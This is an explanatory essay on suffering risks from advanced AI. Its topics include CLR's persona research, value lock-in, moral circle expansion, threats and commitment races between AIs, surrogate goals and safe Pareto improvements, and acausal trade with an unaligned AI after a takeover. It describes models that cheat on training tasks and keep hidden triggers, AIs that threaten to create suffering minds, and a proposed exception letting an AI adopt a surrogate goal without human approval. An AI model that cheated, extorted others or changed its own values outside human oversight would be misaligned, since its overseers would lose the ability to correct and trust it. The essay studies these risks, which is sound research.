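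The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) works on personas because developers cannot always train a behavior directly. For instance, they may be unable to build training tasks on which a model can never cheat, but they might still influence what sort of character the model takes itself to be when it cheats. One method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that gives the bad behavior an innocent explanation. Evans's team found that this too can leave hidden triggers. In a recent paper that CLR lists, Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues refine the method by also training the model on safe examples under varied ordinary prompts. This reduced unwanted behavior to the level of a model trained on clean data.

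CLR's *A Case for Model Persona Research* calls the agenda "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful AIs will resemble today's. A perfectly rational AI's behavior would follow from its goals, beliefs and decision theory, so its personality might make no difference. Heavy reinforcement learning could also gradually remove the human-like characters that models learn from text. In either case, the research would have little bearing on the systems that could cause an s-risk.

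### When alignment largely succeeds

Solving alignment would leave open whose values the AI serves. If developers take care not to favor their own values, their attitudes may matter no more than anyone else's. But if some of them build an AI that shares their values, Faville thinks those values could be locked in indefinitely.

Even developers who don't want to impose their own values would have to decide whose wishes count. One proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Developers would have to decide whether "people" includes animals. If it doesn't, animals' fate would depend on what humans would want for them. Faville accepts that there may be good strategic reasons to exclude animals, but objects that anyone who supports excluding them on principle assumes that animals' own extrapolated wishes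 have no fundamental importance.

Developers might instead give everyone a powerful personal assistant that refuses to harm other humans. They would have to decide whether it may harm animals or artificial minds when its user asks. If it may, people who hate some group of beings could cause an agential s-risk themselves. But Faville thinks such people would probably do the most damage by influencing the values of a single ruling AI.

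Faville suggested in an earlier comment that advocates might prioritize preserving their ability to reach every part of humanity, because of the danger from small groups that never come to care about animals. Faville expects this to become harder, mainly because strong forms of value lock-in seem plausible. If the locked-in values are a list of species that count, dogs might do well and fish badly, so advocates should extend concern to as many species as possible. If they are a general principle of caring about all sentient life, work on any one species matters mostly for how much it strengthens that principle.

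Digital minds would make cruelty much easier. In a comment on whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer), Faville warned that sadists could easily create many minds in extreme suffering. Faville considered this serious enough to support any promising, non-confrontational effort to slow the research, even though emulation might let people escape death. According to *What is malevolence?*, more than 16% of over 37,000 people surveyed agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too. Agreeing with a survey statement is very different from torturing someone, but a few sadists could have a great many victims if minds were easy to copy.

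Faville also thought it would be very beneficial, if possible, to prevent the creation of artificial sentience until society can keep such minds free from significant suffering. Creating them now would probably cause a lot of suffering soon and might establish a form of exploitation that lasts far into the future.

Faville is "overall sceptical" that AI developers' moral attitudes will have an outsized influence on the long-term future, and somewhat unsure that more animal advocacy would reliably change those attitudes. Competition and technical facts probably determine the most basic design decisions. Faville sees a minor reason to continue friendly outreach in regions where many developers live, but worries that targeting developers specifically with animal advocacy could backfire. The scepticism about developers' influence fits awkwardly with the lock-in scenarios, unless company leaders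 or governments choose an AI's values and developers mostly carry out their decisions.

### From present attitudes to future wellbeing

Moral circle expansion could mean changing what people believe or changing what they do. Faville illustrates the difference with John, who is vegan only because he thinks cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to humans, and Mary, who believes animals matter but eats them anyway. Faville tentatively argues that for the long-term future, attitudes like Mary's are the better target. The argument is a chain with three links:

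- **Present attitudes shape future attitudes.** An AI that extrapolates people's wishes would probably look at what they want to value more than at their habits, and several other kinds of lock-in also seem likelier to fix attitudes than behavior.
- **Future attitudes shape future behavior.** Behavior also depends on knowledge and circumstances, but future decision-makers will probably know more and have more control over their surroundings, so less will stand between what they want and what they do.
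- **Future behavior shapes future wellbeing.** If decision-makers can affect the treatment of other beings on a broad scale, advocates can do most by influencing them.

Faville is not very confident in any of these links. People often adjust their beliefs to fit their habits, so someone who comes to care about animals but keeps eating them may stop caring. A totalitarian state could keep its decision-makers badly informed, and an unaligned AI might ignore human attitudes altogether. If each link independently had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be about a third.

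The argument does not depend on lock-in. Faville notes that if values drift at random, a society that starts k points more caring can expect to stay k points ahead, for a total difference of tk over t periods. This fails if values sometimes reverse, because more initial concern could then lead to more hostility later.

Advocacy can also backfire. Visible changes in behavior can provoke opponents, and Faville weakly believes that Republicans would eat more meat if most Democrats were conspicuously vegan. Changes in attitude can go wrong if people come to care about animals but misunderstand what is good for them. For example, someone who thinks any life is better than none might support factory farming for the animals' sake. An AI with inverted values could also turn concern for animals into a reason to hurt them. Overall, Faville worries more about the risks of changing attitudes than of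 changing behavior, even though changing attitudes has the larger potential benefit.

### Preventing hatred or spreading concern

Faville considers whether advocates should work mainly against moral circle exclusion, meaning attitudes such as hatred and disgust. One reason is that intense suffering seems easier to produce than intense happiness and may matter more. Another is that if things go well for a group by default, the main remaining danger may be people who harm it on purpose. For example, if new foods replace meat entirely, there won't be large numbers of farmed animals unless somebody chooses to create them.

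Faville suggests measuring attitudes on a scale such as −3 to 3 and multiplying the negative scores by some factor before averaging. Suppose ten people score +1 on concern for animals. A provocative campaign raises five of them to +2, leaves three at +1 and lowers two to −1. The plain average rises from 1 to 1.1, so the campaign looks like a success. If negative scores count three times as much, the average falls to 0.7. The campaign does harm on this measure whenever the multiplier is above 1.5.

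Faville does not propose a value for the multiplier, and an average may not represent the one person who gains control of an AI. Faville advises advocates to avoid controversial tactics, keep animal advocacy from becoming a partisan cause, and perhaps favor institutional reforms over asking people to change their diets. Faville is very confident that hatred deserves some attention and finds it "somewhat plausible" that advocates should focus on it almost exclusively.

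Against this, Faville cites the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who disputes the idea that natural selection favors selfishness in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He argues that agents who plan ahead will gather resources whatever they ultimately want, because resources help with almost any goal. Selection therefore favors patience. People who care about the distant future will save, invest and seek lasting influence, and will eventually outweigh those who care only about their own near future. Christiano adds that people's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic. If so, influential people who want to help others should greatly outnumber those who want to harm them.

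Christiano went further in *Against moral advocacy* (2013), arguing that changing long-term social values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible.

The argument from patience is weakest when applied to a transition to machine intelligence. In a comment on *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during such a transition, which the essay had not addressed. Selection also takes time, and an early lock-in could fix the values of whoever was in power. Patience does not guarantee kindness, since a fanatic can also plan centuries ahead.

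Christiano also thinks that altruists would create most of the future's value even with only 1% of its resources, because they would be deliberately trying to do good. The same reasoning may apply to people who deliberately try to cause suffering. They could cause most of the future's suffering even if they were greatly outnumbered.

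## Threats and conflict between AI systems

If several powerful AIs have different goals, one might try to get its way by threatening something another values. Suppose one AI wants territory and another cares about the welfare of all sentient beings. The first could threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless the second gives up the territory. The first AI need not care about suffering at all, and would rather not carry out the threat. But if the second refuses and the first carries it out, an agential s-risk has come true.

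A threat to harm simulated strangers works only if the target cares about them. Most people would not give up much to protect them, and more conventional threats would take fewer resources and be more persuasive. An AI with compassionate values would be easier to threaten in this way, so giving an AI good values could increase this particular danger.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) gives reasons why advanced AIs might fight despite their intelligence. Some people expect such AIs to avoid conflict because it leaves every side worse off. But a conflict that everyone regrets afterwards can still look worthwhile beforehand to an AI that is unsure how its rival will respond. And even if two AIs agree that some deal would be better than fighting, they may insist on different deals.

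DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for CLR, gives an example in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource. If neither can check the other's commitment until it has made its own, they may find out too late that their demands add up to 120%. Promising to back down in a clash does not easily solve this, because a rival who knows of the promise can demand more. DiGiovanni still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but considers the usual arguments for this overconfident.

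### Giving in without inviting threats

Mikhail Samin makes one such argument in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. Samin describes a strategy from *planecrash*, a work of fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and argues that the strategy makes threats pointless.

The strategy is easiest to see in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A second player who accepts anything will receive very low offers, while one who rejects everything below $5 encourages fair offers but gets nothing from an unfair one. Yudkowsky's solution is to accept unfair offers with a probability just low enough that the proposer expects to earn less than from a fair offer. If the offer is $4, the proposer would keep $6, so the second player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, and the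 proposer expects slightly less than $5.

The same idea applies to threats. The payoffs in this table are only an illustration.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target gives in | +3 | −3 |
| Threat, and the threatener carries it out | −1 | −8 |

If the target gives in with probability p, the threatener's expected gain is 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1. This is negative when p is below 1/4, so threatening a target that gives in 24% of the time is unprofitable. If someone threatens it anyway, the target loses 6.8 on average, slightly less than the 8 it would lose by always refusing.

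How often a target can give in without making threats worthwhile depends on the payoffs. Samin's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who holds course while the other swerves gets 5, a fair arrangement gives each driver 2, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. With these numbers, a driver can swerve 97% of the time and an opponent who never swerves will still average less than 2.

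### Faville's objection

Yudkowsky's solution works if the threatener looks at the target's policy before deciding whether to make a threat. Faville replied to Samin that the threatener has the same incentive as the target to commit regardless of what the other side does. In the example, if the threatener is certain to follow through, the target loses 3 by giving in and 8 by refusing, so it does better to give in. A threatener that expects this has a reason to commit to threatening. If the target has also committed to refusing, the threatener gets −1 and the target −8.

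Faville distinguished dependent strategies, which vary with the other side's strategy, from non-dependent ones, which do not. Refusing every threat is non-dependent, and so is applying Yudkowsky's solution to every threat, whatever led to it. A threatener can also be non-dependent, by making threats whenever the target would lose by refusing, regardless of the target's policy. A target with a dependent strategy might refuse more often if the threatener had accurately predicted its response before making the threat, and less often otherwise. A non-dependent strategy does well against an opponent who adapts to it but badly against another non-dependent strategy.

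A threatener may end up carrying out its threat even when both sides are rational. Suppose it has to commit before it knows the target's policy, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the target always gives in and a 70% chance that it never does. Committing is then worth 0.2 to the threatener on average, so it commits. If its estimate is right, it carries out the threat 70% of the time.

DiGiovanni made a similar point in 2026, in the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Samin had written that smart agents would straightforwardly solve the problem. DiGiovanni replied that it may be irrational to threaten someone known to follow Yudkowsky's solution, but that a threatener may commit to a threat because it expects the target to follow some other policy.

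Samin advises treating a committed threatener like any other. A stone with "Threat" written on it should get the same response as a thinking opponent, because making an exception for stones gives others a reason to act like them. One commenter objected that anyone would swerve to avoid a real boulder, so agents could gain by passing themselves off as boulders. Samin replied that the target should swerve for natural boulders but not for those that somebody sent to influence it. The response then seems to depend on how the threat came about, which the target may be unable to tell. The advice also doesn't help a target whose opponent has already committed by mistake.

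Some further factor might break the symmetry in favor of either threateners or their targets. Faville gave the example of cooperation among targets, which would help them because threats become less profitable if many potential victims refuse together. Faville thought other factors could help threateners, but did not name any.

Reputation could favor either side. A target that gives in encourages others to threaten it, but a threatener that follows through makes its next threat more credible and may gain respect, as members of the mafia sometimes do. *Factors of extortion scenarios* concludes that such signals probably hurt threateners in most cases, but that this is far from clear. In the worked example, a threatener that commits against a stubborn target loses 1, while a target that refuses a committed threatener loses 5 more than if it had given in, so stubbornness hurts the threatener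 less.

### Updatelessness and commitment races

Samin's argument relies on agents that are updateless, meaning they follow the policy that looked best before they learned their situation, even when departing from it now looks better. Martín Soto explains this with a coin toss in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. If the coin lands heads, the player decides whether to pay $100. If it lands tails, the player receives $1,000, but only if they would have paid on heads. A player who has seen heads gains nothing by paying, but before the toss a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless player pays.

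An updateless target can likewise refuse a threat even when refusing would now leave it worse off, because a policy of refusing looked best beforehand. But for the same reason, an updateless threatener can carry out a threat even when doing so leaves it worse off. Each acts on its earlier beliefs about the other, and those beliefs may be incompatible.

Soto, who draws on discussions with CLR staff, describes how this could lead to a commitment race, in which each agent hurries to commit first. In Chicken, a driver who waits to see what the opponent does lets the opponent decide the result. Even thinking about the opponent can be a disadvantage, since a driver who works out that the opponent will not swerve has a reason to swerve. An agent might therefore commit to aggression after very little thought, and if both agents do this, they crash.

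Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent can still learn new information and respond as its earlier self would have wanted, so the information should not normally harm it. Soto agreed, but said the agent must still decide in advance which of its actions may depend on which information. Too much dependence lets others exploit it, and too little can prevent it from avoiding a crash. The best balance depends on what it expects of others, and agents with different expectations may choose incompatible policies.

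Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will automatically solve the problem. As a Go player improves, beating a human gets easier, but beating a copy of oneself does not, because the copy improves too. Bargaining between superintelligences may be more like playing against a copy. But smarter agents would also find better ways to cooperate, and Soto accepts that these might outweigh the difficulty. Soto thinks agents can probably do almost all their thinking safely in practice. Soto's disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how confident anyone should be that superintelligences will coordinate.

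### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

AIs that cannot rule out threats might still make them less destructive through safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which leave every party at least as well off however the bargaining turns out. One example is a surrogate goal, where an AI that expects threats comes to care about preventing some harmless outcome, such as the appearance of a meaningless symbol. Threateners then target that instead of what the AI originally valued. If the AI refuses to give in, the threatener produces the symbol, which causes no suffering.

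According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at CLR in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea, adding a decoy to an AI's goals, in an Arbital article.

To continue the illustration, suppose the target gives in to 30% of threats. For each threat, the target then loses 6.5 on average and the threatener gains 0.2. Now suppose the target adopts a surrogate goal and still gives in 30% of the time, and that the threatener loses 0.9 instead of 1 when it carries out the harmless threat. By its original values, the target now loses 0.9 on average, while the threatener gains 0.27. Both do better, although the target gives in no more often.

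DiGiovanni discusses several conditions that such a scheme may have to meet:

- **The target responds to both kinds of threat in the same way.** If it gave in less often to threats against the surrogate goal, the threatener would go back to the original kind. If it gave in more often, it would attract more threats. The threatener also has to be able to verify this.
- **Nobody bargains harder because failure has become cheaper.** An AI might demand 60% whether or not its rival takes part in the scheme, but have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the rival would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether that would be a problem.
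- **The target adopts the surrogate goal early enough.** It arguably has to do so before it makes any other commitments about bargaining. Otherwise an agent with nothing to lose from the new threats could be the one that sets its demands.
- **The agents settle on the same SPI.** If each insists on the version that suits it best, they are back to the original bargaining problem.

DiGiovanni credits Faville and Lukas Finnveden with helping to identify a possible gap in this theory. In 2024 DiGiovanni and colleagues described conditions under which each agent would choose the same SPI out of self-interest. They assumed that agents who opt out would not bargain harder against those who take part, since they would then lose the milder outcome on offer if bargaining failed. But an agent that fears exploitation might avoid looking closely at its rivals and go by a crude sign, such as whether they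 use SPIs at all. It might then be more aggressive towards those who do. The choice between dependent and non-dependent strategies may therefore also be an obstacle to SPIs, the proposed remedy.

SPIs can also take forms other than surrogate goals. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs are negotiating over a successor's values. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep their demands but agree that, if the demands clash, each will attempt a takeover without using the device, which would still be a conflict but a less destructive one.

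*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs based on promises that others can check by watching what happens. One type is disarmament, in which agents promise not to take certain actions. Agents might also settle a dispute by playing a substitute game, with an agreed rule for turning its result into a real outcome. Because any breach would be visible, agents may need less ability to inspect one another's reasoning to use these methods.

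### CLR's research and the case for prevention

The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February 2026 on how AI companies could make AIs more likely to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and published DiGiovanni's agenda in April. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, so the agenda focuses on early mistakes that could rule them out.

For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its own values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone. Developers who have never heard of surrogate goals would have no reason to include this exception.

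CLR has also begun testing whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, and has posted a brief report on the first tests. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains how to look for mistakes that are unambiguously bad. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, though they help with some conceptual tasks. This is weak evidence about how future AIs will bargain. DiGiovanni accepts that it is unclear how well such results will carry over, and that clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of cases.

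The research could also do harm. If developers taught AIs to be wary of hasty commitments, the AIs might put off commitments that SPIs need. DiGiovanni therefore wants to correct narrow errors in reasoning and leave models' general bargaining behavior alone.

One reader of the agenda asked why powerful AIs would not work this out themselves. They may well do so, but earlier people and AIs could already have made binding commitments by then. The case for working on the problem now depends on how likely such early commitments are, and nobody has a good estimate.

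Faville cites an argument that AIs able to inspect one another could avoid most of the harm from executed threats, even if they could not stop others from making threats. Despite this argument and the factors that favor the targets of threats, Faville still thinks it matters to prevent harmful threats "by or against AIs that humanity deploys". This could be true even if such threats are unlikely, because the harm could be severe.

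### Could trade save humanity from an unaligned AI?

In a comment about acausal insurance, Faville applies some of the same ideas to the question of whether an unaligned AI might spare humanity. The comment appeared under David Matolcsi's LessWrong post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (29 September 2024), which disputes AI safety researcher Nate Soares's view that decision theory will not save humanity. Matolcsi traces the idea of persuading an AI in this way to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007.

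Suppose, for example, that humanity has a 15% chance of building a good AI and an 85% chance of building an unaligned one. The good AI would give ten planets to the unaligned AI's goals, provided that the unaligned AI would have left one planet to humans. Before anyone knows which AI will exist, the unaligned AI's goals gain 1.5 planets on average from this deal and lose 0.85. An updateless unaligned AI would therefore spare the planet even though its trading partner turned out not to exist, like the player who pays $100 after seeing heads.

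Soares thought that other agents would give humanity's good AI almost no weight if humanity was in fact too incompetent to build it. Faville replied that many agents would ignore that knowledge and use the earlier odds, which are much better than Soares's figure of 2^−75. But Faville said the trade could still fail if the unaligned AI had a better deal available or strongly disliked what it had to do in return. Faville was also unsure how many AIs from Earth would be "updateless", meaning that they would use the earlier odds in this way.

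Faville's 30% estimate for survival through an insurance trade assumes that humanity does not survive to a similar extent in some way that takes fewer resources. The two lower estimates are 15% for something resembling evidential cooperation in large worlds and 10% for other similar-looking schemes that differ more substantially.

In evidential cooperation, agents who reason alike treat their own choices as evidence of what the others will choose, so each has a reason to act on a compromise between all their values. One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* concludes that an agent's own values should then have very little influence on its actions.

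Faville stated the condition about easier ways to survive only for the 30% estimate, and did not say how far the three routes overlap, so the estimates cannot be added to give a 55% chance of survival. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* instead gives a chance of extinction, about 25% if AI takes over. That figure also allows for AIs that care slightly about humans, which would probably count as an easier way to survive under Faville's condition.

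Faville ranked keeping people out of terrible situations above securing good ones, and ranked using any bargaining power for "less parochial goals" above both. Faville considered the details of insurance schemes less important than understanding acausal interactions more broadly, which could be very important and time-sensitive. An AI that accepts offers from agents it cannot observe might also give in to their threats.
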